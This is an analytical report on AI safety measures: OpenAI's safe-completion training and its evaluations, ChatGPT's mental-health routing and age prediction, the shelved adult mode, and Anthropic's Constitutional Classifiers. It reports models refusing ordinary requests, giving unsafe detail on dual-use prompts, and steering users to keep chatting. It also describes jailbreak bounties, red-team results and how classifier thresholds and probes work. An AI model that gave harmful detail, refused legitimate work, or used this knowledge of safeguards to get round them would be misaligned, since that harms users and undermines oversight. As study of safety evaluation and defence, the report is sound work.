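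The main test used about 9,000 anonymised prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and each model answered every prompt four times. Two thirds of the prompts concerned illicit activity, and the rest concerned hate, erotic content or sensitive information. A reasoning model labelled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and graded each answer as safe or unsafe. It also rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

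GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 on benign, dual-use and malicious prompts. The gain was 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. OpenAI mentions one exception in a footnote, a slight drop in safety on malicious prompts about illicit activity.

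That small regression matters because this group includes requests for help with weapons and cybercrime. A flat refusal is the safest answer to such a request, but safe-completion training gives flat refusals little reward. This encourages the model to add something, which may sometimes break the policy. OpenAI thinks the extra failures are probably less severe. It also concedes that its labelling is conservative, so some of the "malicious" prompts were arguably dual-use.

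In the controlled pair, the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts rose by more than one point. Answers can score higher without helping with anything harmful, because the scale gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to safety education, and 3 to a concrete alternative that advances the user's stated goal. For example, a model that declines to explain how to pick a lock but suggests calling a locksmith can score two points more than one that only refuses.

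OpenAI also graded how harmful the unsafe answers were, on a four-level scale from negligible to high that combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. In both pairs, the unsafe answers from the safe-completion model were less harmful. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

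These are shares of unsafe answers, so they don't by themselves show how much harm there was, which also depends on how many unsafe answers each model gave. GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer than o3 on the biology prompts, so the number of answers with moderate or high harm must have fallen by at least 65%. The difference within the controlled pair was more modest. The two models were about equally safe on the biology prompts, and safe completion made the safe answers about half a point more helpful.

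Finally, OpenAI chose 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and had three to five people compare the two answers to each prompt without knowing which model wrote them. The safety rows show the share of answers that reviewers rated safe or borderline safe, and the helpfulness rows leave out ties.

| Reviewers' judgment | Models compared | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Controlled pair | 87% | 90% |
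| Safe | o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful of the two | Controlled pair | 30% | 53% |
| More helpful of the two | o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 32% | 56% |

Clearly unsafe answers, the worst of the four ratings, fell by 33% in the controlled pair and by 50% from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking.

### Grading against a policy that has moved

The gains of 9 and 10 points were measured by a grader applying OpenAI's own policy, which had just changed. OpenAI doesn't say which version the grader used, but it was presumably the new one. If so, the rule change could have widened the gap by itself, as with the Model Spec adherence scores. Under the new policy, o3's full answers to innocently worded questions count as unsafe, while GPT-5 Thinking's overviews of car theft count as safe.

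Grading both models under the old policy as well would show how much of the gain comes from the rule change. The controlled pair doesn't show this, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the refusal-trained model learned the old policy or the new one.

The objection applies only partly to the severity grades, because OpenAI didn't give its policy to the model that assigned them, so a looser rule could not make an answer look less harmful. But the policy still determined which answers were included, because OpenAI reports severity only for answers it had already graded as unsafe. If the new policy permits an overview that helps a criminal, that overview is missing from the figures. An appendix shows the results as shares of all answers, but each bar's height equals the model's share of unsafe answers, so permitted overviews still seem to be missing.

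The human ratings are better evidence because they also cover permitted answers, and OpenAI did not show its policy to the reviewers. The reviewers still judged GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3, so the new policy can't explain the whole improvement. The 5-point gain in their ratings is about half the gains on dual-use and malicious prompts under OpenAI's policy. This comparison is rough because the reviewers' prompts included benign ones, where o3 probably had less room to improve.

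The gain reviewers found in the controlled pair was only 3 points, and OpenAI describes those two models as matched on safety. This suggests that part of GPT-5 Thinking's advantage over o3 comes from other differences between the models. OpenAI suggests instead that stronger models learn safe completion more effectively, and both explanations could be true.

Human reviewers can also miss harmful details. OpenAI recruited people with a strong record on knowledge-worker tasks, who are not necessarily experts on weapons or hacking. They would recognise a bomb recipe, but they might overlook a sentence in a general answer that would help a competent attacker.

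### Red teams and later scores

OpenAI also recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to try to get help with planning violent attacks. They talked to GPT-5 Thinking and o3 in parallel without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5 Thinking safer in 65.1% of comparisons. OpenAI attributes this to the level of detail in the answers and to safe-completion training. These judges know the subject, and their judgments support the human ratings. But the test only compares the two models, so the answer with less detail can win even if both contain too much.

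Microsoft's AI Red Team, which had more than 70 experts and ran almost a million automated adversarial conversations, also judged GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3 on dangerous capabilities and harmful content. It found that multi-turn attacks tailored to the model occasionally succeeded, but they took a lot of effort and the harm was generally moderate. Such attacks are a particular concern for safe completion because a series of general answers could add up to a detailed one.

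The improvement is less consistent for the fast model that answers most questions. Compared with GPT-4o, its predecessor, it did significantly better on prompts about violent and non-violent crime, which OpenAI credits to safe completion. It did significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's researchers reviewed the sexual exploitation failures and considered them low in severity. When OpenAI added known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the fast model avoided unsafe answers on 93.4% of prompts about non-violent crime and similar illicit activity, compared with 93.7% for GPT-4o.

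OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) shows how much a safety score can depend on what the developer tests. OpenAI wrote a new test for conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. ChatGPT's default model from August passed 27.3% of the time, and the version released on October 3 passed 92.6%. OpenAI did not have such a test when it launched the August version, so the launch scores could not have shown the problem.

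That jump is large partly because OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which made a low score for the August version close to guaranteed. Scores on the older tests rose less, from 72.0% to 80.0% on non-violent crime and from 78.2% to 83.4% on violent crime. OpenAI doesn't attribute these gains to safe completion in particular.

### Do outside tests agree?

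The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, claims that safe completion prevents unsafe answers less effectively than refusal did, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's conclusion (MLex, *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says*, 2025). CCDH sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that 63 of GPT-5's answers (53%) contained harmful content, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%).

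A difference of 11 answers is weak evidence, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six if the two sets of answers were independent samples. But CCDH also tested prompts about self-harm, which is not among the four categories in OpenAI's 9,000 prompts. Safe completion could therefore have reduced harm from questions about crime while not helping vulnerable users, or while making things worse for them. OpenAI's October scores suggest there was room for improvement. On prompts about self-harm instructions, the August version avoided unsafe answers 80.5% of the time and the October version 89.0%.

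CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, a gap too large to be due to chance. CCDH accuses OpenAI of trading safety for user retention, but the training reward could also explain the gap, because a model can be rewarded for helpfulness when it declines and then offers something else. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question ends with two such offers. Continuing could be good or bad for somebody in distress, depending on what the model writes next, so the 99% figure doesn't measure harm. CCDH's complaint that GPT-5 often put warnings right next to the risky content is more serious, because a safe completion is supposed to leave that content out.

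Other researchers confirm that GPT-5 rarely refuses. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) asked models to describe images that contained written requests for dangerous or illegal help. GPT-5 refused 2.8% of the time, while GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 70.4%. The researchers wanted models to describe the image, warn about the text and avoid repeating it. GPT-5 did this in only 2.2% of cases, which they consider a failure of safe completion. The danger seems small, though, since repeating "How to make a bomb?" doesn't explain how to make one.

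GPT-5 also refuses very few ordinary medical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports a GPT-5 refusal rate of 0.0% to 0.4% on written biomedical tests. Two older Claude models had equally low rates, so safe-completion training isn't necessary to achieve them.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) is the most direct independent test of the idea behind safe completion. It uses 115 sets of prompts, each containing a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. It tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5. Another language model graded every answer for harm and helpfulness, without relying on OpenAI's policy.

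GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 0.56 against an average of 0.42. The score multiplies helpfulness by safety, much like the reward OpenAI uses in training, so it favours the kind of answer OpenAI trains its models to give. Even with this advantage, GPT-5.4 was far from a perfect score.

The findings about high-level answers are more worrying for OpenAI's approach. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by type and averaged the results over all the models:

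| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. Models may give high-level answers to riskier prompts, so this doesn't show that removing detail makes an answer more dangerous. But an answer without instructions can still explain a mechanism or point out a weak spot, so OpenAI's second type of response, high-level guidance without operational detail, may be less safe than OpenAI assumes. OpenAI's training also rewards offering a safer alternative, which did much better here.

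These percentages describe 20 models from several developers, and most of the models were not trained with OpenAI's method. The percentages also depend on an imperfect grader, which the researchers checked against four computer science undergraduates on 120 prompts. On dual-use prompts, the grader's harm ratings differed from the students' by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while the students differed from each other by 0.56.

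One problem in GPT-5.4's results is sensitivity to wording, which safe completion was supposed to reduce. When Uppaal and colleagues gave the model paraphrases of the same dual-use prompt, its scores varied by 0.27 on average within each set of paraphrases. Among its safe answers alone, they varied by only 0.08. Most of the variation therefore came from paraphrases that changed its answer from safe to unsafe, or the reverse.

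The other problem is that OpenAI justified its looser policy by the better judgment of reasoning models, but GPT-5.4 sometimes gave unsafe detail even when it could judge the request correctly. Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 chose a limited answer or a refusal more often than an unrestricted answer.

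## ChatGPT's mental-health limits, age prediction and the shelved adult mode

OpenAI explained its looser policy on questions about crime in a research paper on GPT-5. Two months later, on October 14, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument about mental health and sex in a post on X. He wrote that OpenAI had new safety tools and could therefore relax ChatGPT's restrictions, and that around December it would also start allowing erotica for verified adults. This is the most explicit public statement that a developer would respond to better safety tools by allowing more. But OpenAI never released the erotica, and Altman did not say which other restrictions he meant.

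### How ChatGPT became more restrictive

In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. A week later, OpenAI published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), a preview of 120 days of safety work. OpenAI planned to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and to introduce parental controls within a month.

By late September OpenAI was testing the new routing, and some users had reacted strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that when a conversation touches on a sensitive or emotional subject, the system can send a single message to a reasoning model, or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects, and then switch back. This resembles a fallback to a weaker model, except that OpenAI chooses the second model because it handles these subjects more carefully.

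Routing of this kind will catch many people who are fine. OpenAI later estimated that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others (both rates are invented). In a million messages, it would flag 90 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only about 8% of the messages it reroutes would show such signs.

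Altman conceded in his October post that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no mental-health problems.

### Altman's two promises

According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", had "new tools" and would therefore "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He did not name the tools, but by then OpenAI had the routing system, parental controls and an updated default model, released on October 3.

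Altman presented erotica as part of a principle, "treat adult users like adults", and promised it only to users OpenAI had verified as adults. The promise depended on OpenAI's ability to tell adults from minors, since better answers to people in distress would not keep a 15-year-old out.

By OpenAI's own account, better tools were its reason for relaxing restrictions, which makes this a case of offsetting. Whether it would leave people worse off depends on the starting point. Suppose ChatGPT contributed to 100 serious harms a month before the restrictions, the restrictions halved that to 50, and the new tools then prevented 65% of the remaining harm, which is roughly OpenAI's later estimate for unwanted answers. Keeping the restrictions as well as the tools would leave about 18 harms a month, and lifting the restrictions would leave 35. Altman could fairly call 35 safer than 100 or 50, while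 a critic could fairly say that lifting the restrictions had doubled the harm from 18.

A developer may also want a looser rule for reasons other than the safety gain that makes it acceptable. Axios points out that the move could help OpenAI sign up paying subscribers. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recalls that Altman told an interviewer in August 2025 he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. Altman also said that OpenAI could do many things that would increase growth or revenue in the short term but conflict with its long-term goals, and that it was sometimes tempted to.

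Altman defended the October plan on grounds of freedom, comparing it to the way society treats R-rated films. He promised adults more freedom while setting new limits for teenagers (Fortune, 2025). The investor Mark Cuban replied that he didn't see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough", and that nobody yet knew how addictive language models could be.

### What OpenAI published about the tools

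OpenAI released its evidence 13 days after Altman's post, so readers could not check his claim when he made it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal answers and rated ChatGPT's. It also lists product changes, such as wider access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

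OpenAI evaluated the updated model in three ways. It estimated how much less often the new model gave unwanted answers in real use than the August version of GPT-5 did. It ran both versions on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations per subject and graded the answers automatically. Clinicians also compared the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o.

| Subject | Fall in unwanted answers, real use | Score on hard tests, August | Score on hard tests, October | Fall in unwanted answers against GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
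|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

All three methods found that the model had clearly improved at these conversations, but the clinicians found smaller gains than the automated graders did. On the hard automated tests, failures on emotional reliance fell from 50% to 3%, a 94% drop, compared with 42% in the clinicians' ratings. The two figures use different older models as baselines, so they aren't directly comparable, but the clinicians' figure is probably the safer guide to how much the answers improved. Even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

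For real use, OpenAI reports how far the rate of unwanted answers fell but not the rate itself. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it claimed more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users by September 2026. If the same share held, that would be about 1.5 million people a week, so the remaining risk could be large even at a rate of 0.35%.

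Unwanted answers also included any that did "not fully comply" with OpenAI's guidelines, so the category covered both clumsy replies and dangerous ones.

OpenAI measured all this while ChatGPT was still supposed to refuse erotica, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would behave as a sexual partner in a long roleplay. For emotional reliance, an 80% fall in the rate of unwanted answers means that the number of such conversations could grow roughly fivefold before the number of unwanted answers returned to its earlier level. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Nobody knows whether allowing erotica would have multiplied that share by five or hardly changed it.

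Altman promised to relax the restrictions "in most cases", but the only specific change he described was that users would soon have more control over ChatGPT's tone and personality, such as having it act like a friend. Without a list of the restrictions that OpenAI added in 2025 and later removed, outsiders can't tell how much of this promise it kept. In the month Altman made the promise, OpenAI tightened its written rules by extending the Model Spec's guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance.

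### Age prediction and its two errors

OpenAI announced its plans for age prediction a month before Altman mentioned erotica. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) presents the system as protection for teenagers, whose safety the company puts ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. When the system rolled out on January 20, 2026, it had a second purpose, because OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026).

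OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active, their usage over time and the age they gave. If the model predicts that the user may be a minor, or if the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay.

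The age-prediction classifier can miss a minor by treating them as an adult, or produce a false positive by treating an adult as a minor. An adult who runs into the limits can remove them by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company, though this means giving up some privacy. A teenager whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to report the error. Because OpenAI can correct false positives more easily than misses, it makes sense to accept many more false positives.

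OpenAI published no error rates. The best-known figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026, which other outlets relayed. Sherwood News gives it as minors classified as adults "some 12% of the time". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says that this was the rate "at one point", so OpenAI may have improved the system since. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* sets it beside a figure of 100 million underage users a week. If the rate held for all of them, ChatGPT would treat 12 million minors as adults:

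0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

The rate probably does not hold for all of them. Teenagers who give their real age at sign-up get the protections automatically, so the system only has to find those who don't, and 12 million could be much too high. But teenagers who lie about their age may be harder to recognise than the minors in OpenAI's tests, and they are the ones most likely to look for erotica.

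The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the system had an error rate of about 10% in internal testing and could therefore misclassify one in ten users. This may be the same number rounded, but as worded it measures errors across all users. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, of whom 100 million are minors. At a 10% error rate, the system would misclassify 100 million people. If 12 million of them were minors, the other 88 million would be adults, nearly 10% of all adult users.

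OpenAI could reduce the misses by moving the threshold, at the expense of adults. The bell curves from the invented classifier example in the first section give a sense of how much. Assume that the system misses 12% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults, and that the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distributions are then about 2.46 standard deviations apart, and other thresholds would give these results for 100 million minors and 900 million adults:

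| Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|
| 12% (12 million) | 10% (90 million) |
| 5% (5 million) | 21% (188 million) |
| 1% (1 million) | 45% (403 million) |

To cut misses to 1%, OpenAI would have to place nearly half of all adults in the teenage version until they sent a selfie. The real distributions surely look different, but any system that guesses age from behaviour faces a similar trade-off.

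The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on what ChatGPT allows adults to do, so adult mode could have increased that harm even if the error rate stayed the same. Under the current rules, a 14-year-old misclassified as an adult loses some protections but still can't get erotica, because ChatGPT restricts it for everyone. With adult mode available, the same mistake might have given the 14-year-old access to it.

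That assumes OpenAI would have relied on prediction. Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, and The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's app code mentioned age verification for a feature called "Citron Mode", but The Next Web describes an approach that used AI prediction instead of hard identity checks. If OpenAI had checked every adult-mode user's ID, the 12% figure would have mattered far less.

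### From a December launch to an indefinite hold

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. It planned to start with text, without erotic images, audio or video.

In January OpenAI briefed its wellbeing and AI council, eight researchers and other experts it had chosen. The Decoder, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the members unanimously opposed adult mode. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead with adult mode.

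Better age prediction would address only the council's worry about minors. Emotional dependence can harm adults too, and the October figures were OpenAI's best evidence about it. The company's own advisers evidently found them unpersuasive, though they may have objected to what was still unknown rather than to the figures themselves.

In early March OpenAI delayed the feature again, saying it wanted to focus on other products. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved adult mode indefinitely, and OpenAI confirmed it. According to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before making a decision. That reason fits poorly with Altman's confidence five months earlier, when that research did not exist either.

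The other reasons come from press reports, partly from unnamed people:

- Engineers struggled to train models to write erotica after earlier training had taught them to avoid it. When they used data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which proved hard to filter out.
- Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".
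- Some employees doubted that the project fitted the company's mission.
- Executives wanted to drop side projects. OpenAI closed its Sora video app in the same week.

The training problem is the most informative of these about offsetting. A ban on all erotica keeps the model well away from illegal content, and permitting most erotica would remove that margin. OpenAI had tested the October 2025 model on deliberately difficult prompts while erotica was still prohibited. The model gave unsafe answers to 9% of the prompts about sexual exploitation and 4.1% of those about sexual content involving minors. Both rates had roughly halved since August, but neither left much room for a looser rule.

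It isn't clear how much safety influenced the decision. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, and a company that expected large profits might have kept working on the filters. OpenAI did not go ahead with the announced loosening, but it kept the safeguards that would have made it possible, including age prediction, which it used to restrict what teenagers could do.

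OpenAI also kept improving ChatGPT's mental-health safeguards. In 2026 it introduced safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with the summaries and without them. If that is right, the safeguard makes ChatGPT almost no worse for ordinary users, and OpenAI would not need to loosen anything to compensate.

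### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a stricter version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that this version applies automatically to anyone who gives an age in that range or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The teen version runs in the same app, with different settings, prompts and classifiers. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and, since the launch, eating disorders.

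In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's media, asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age. In October the nonprofit published its own tests in *ChatGPT for Teens*, which covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after. The testers rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

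Their result on false ages bears directly on adult mode. The testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and used them over many days, in some cases telling ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version. This doesn't give an error rate, because adults working through test prompts may not show the teenage behavior the system looks for. But stating an age outright is about the strongest signal a user can give, and a system that doesn't act on it would probably miss many real teenagers who signed up as adults.

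ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay on the teenage accounts. Its answers to users in crisis were more mixed. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* gives the results for such prompts before and after the launch:

| ChatGPT's answer | Before | After |
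|---|---|---|
| Gave a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Answers had also become about half as long, which may explain why some hotline numbers disappeared. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage settings may not be the cause. Either way, teenagers in crisis saw fewer hotline numbers after a launch that OpenAI had advertised as adding protection.

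OpenAI disputes Common Sense Media's findings on parental alerts. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, and it told Marketplace that most of the testing may have finished before then (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). Common Sense Media says some of its accounts had been linked for longer.

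OpenAI's objection is reasonable for the newer accounts, but it doesn't explain the slow alerts on an older account that the testers had used for weeks before the launch. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of the prompts sent from that account warranted a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis message. After the launch, another long-running account produced two alerts within an hour, so the system may have become faster. The objection is also irrelevant to the missing hotlines and to the accounts registered as adults. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests, so the tests are harder to dismiss as the work of a hostile group.

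### The position in December 2026

Adult mode had apparently not launched by December 2026, and no revival of the plan had become public. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from the Brazilian news outlet Crítica, reported in September that the project had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica.

The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. In November, OpenAI announced further restrictions in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Users who try to generate sexual material involving children now see a warning that points them to specialised support, and OpenAI suspends their accounts for 24 hours.

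At the same time, OpenAI released a new image classifier for detecting such material, initially to selected outside organisations. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Each flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to be abusive (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). The gain in these tests came entirely from fewer false positives, which saves human reviewers work.

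## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Between February 2025 and January 2026 they came to need much less compute, refused fewer requests, and probably became harder to bypass, whereas OpenAI's new image classifier improved only in its false positives. Anthropic doesn't appear to have permitted any new weapons-related content in that time, so the classifiers seem to have made fewer errors without a looser content policy. However, Anthropic also relied on them to release more capable models, and more capable models can add risk even when the rules stay the same.

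### From a written list to a filter

Each classifier starts from a constitution, which consists of written lists of restricted and permitted content. Sharma and colleagues published the lists for their chemical-weapons classifier. The restricted list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading export controls. The permitted list includes the chemistry of batteries, cooking and fireworks, and very basic information about chemical weapons.

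The permitted list also includes hacking into hospitals and planning an assassination. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with either, but it leaves them to other safeguards, so blocking them would count as a false positive for the chemical-weapons classifier.

Sharma and colleagues turned the lists into training data using a version of Claude trained only to be helpful, which rarely refuses. It wrote requests covering every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers removed stray refusals and made many variants of the rest by translating it, paraphrasing it and disguising it with known jailbreaks. They also added harmless requests collected from contractors.

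They trained an input classifier and an output classifier on this data. The output classifier doesn't see the user's request.

The permitted list also helped the classifiers catch harmful requests. When the researchers left out the data generated from it, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks. This happened because the researchers chose the combination of thresholds that blocked the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry can stay under those limits only with a high threshold, which lets more harmful requests through. With this procedure, any gain in accuracy leads to fewer missed harmful requests rather than fewer false positives, unless the developer changes the limits.

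### The 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a subject. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

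The improved version covered only chemical weapons. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on real Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reported in its February 2025 announcement of the method that this rise was not statistically significant.

Even so, the rise was probably real. The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic computed separate error bars for the refusal rates with and without classifiers, but classifiers can only add to the refusals Claude already makes. If both rates cover the same conversations, as seems likely, chance didn't produce the 19 extra refusals, and the true increase was between about 0.2 and 0.55 points.

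A working chemist would also have been blocked much more often than the 0.38 average suggests. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science problems.

The 4.4% figure is also weak evidence of how well the system resists a determined attacker, who can change tactics after each failure. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week. It held for five days, and then four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because they got automatic feedback on how well they were doing and Anthropic didn't fix weaknesses during the week.

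Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and one good answer doesn't get a novice very far. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. A novice completes each step with probability 95% if Claude answers in full and 50% if it gives half the detail. They assume, based on their most successful tester, that an attacker gets full answers 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The chance of completing one step is then

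0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

A novice's chance of finishing a ten-step process falls from 60% with an unguarded model (0.95¹⁰) to 7% with a guarded one (0.77¹⁰), and the relative gap widens as steps are added. This calculation assumes that the novice can't recover from a bad answer by asking again. Real users can, so the actual protection may be weaker.

### A probe that screens everything

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described the successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers. Its first stage is a probe that screens all traffic, and its second is a stronger classifier that reads the request and the answer together.

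The probe computes one score for each token t:

z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

ψ(t) stands for Claude's internal activations at that token, and W and b are numbers learned in training. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one openly available model, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a similar running average in deployment, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a block.

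Training the probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to score each token. Suppose two conversations open with the same innocent question about laboratory glassware, and only one turns to nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the predicted probability of harm for the shared opening towards 50%, although the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's contribution to the training error by the exponential of its smoothed score. If three tokens score −3, −1 and 4, the third gets 99% of the weight. This weighting adds almost no penalty when the probe scores the glassware question as harmless, but a large one when it confidently flags a harmless exchange.

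In the deployed system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the final score combines both judgments:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a classifier score that strongly indicates a harmless exchange can outweigh a probe score that mildly indicates a harmful one. This helps because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier adversarial testing, pairing the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, and used less computing power.

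### 1,736 hours of attacks

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack four systems in turn, with a maximum reward that rose to $35,000. Each tester looked for one technique that would get answers to eight weapons-related questions. Language models graded the answers against a list of key details, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to at least six of the eight questions.

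| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

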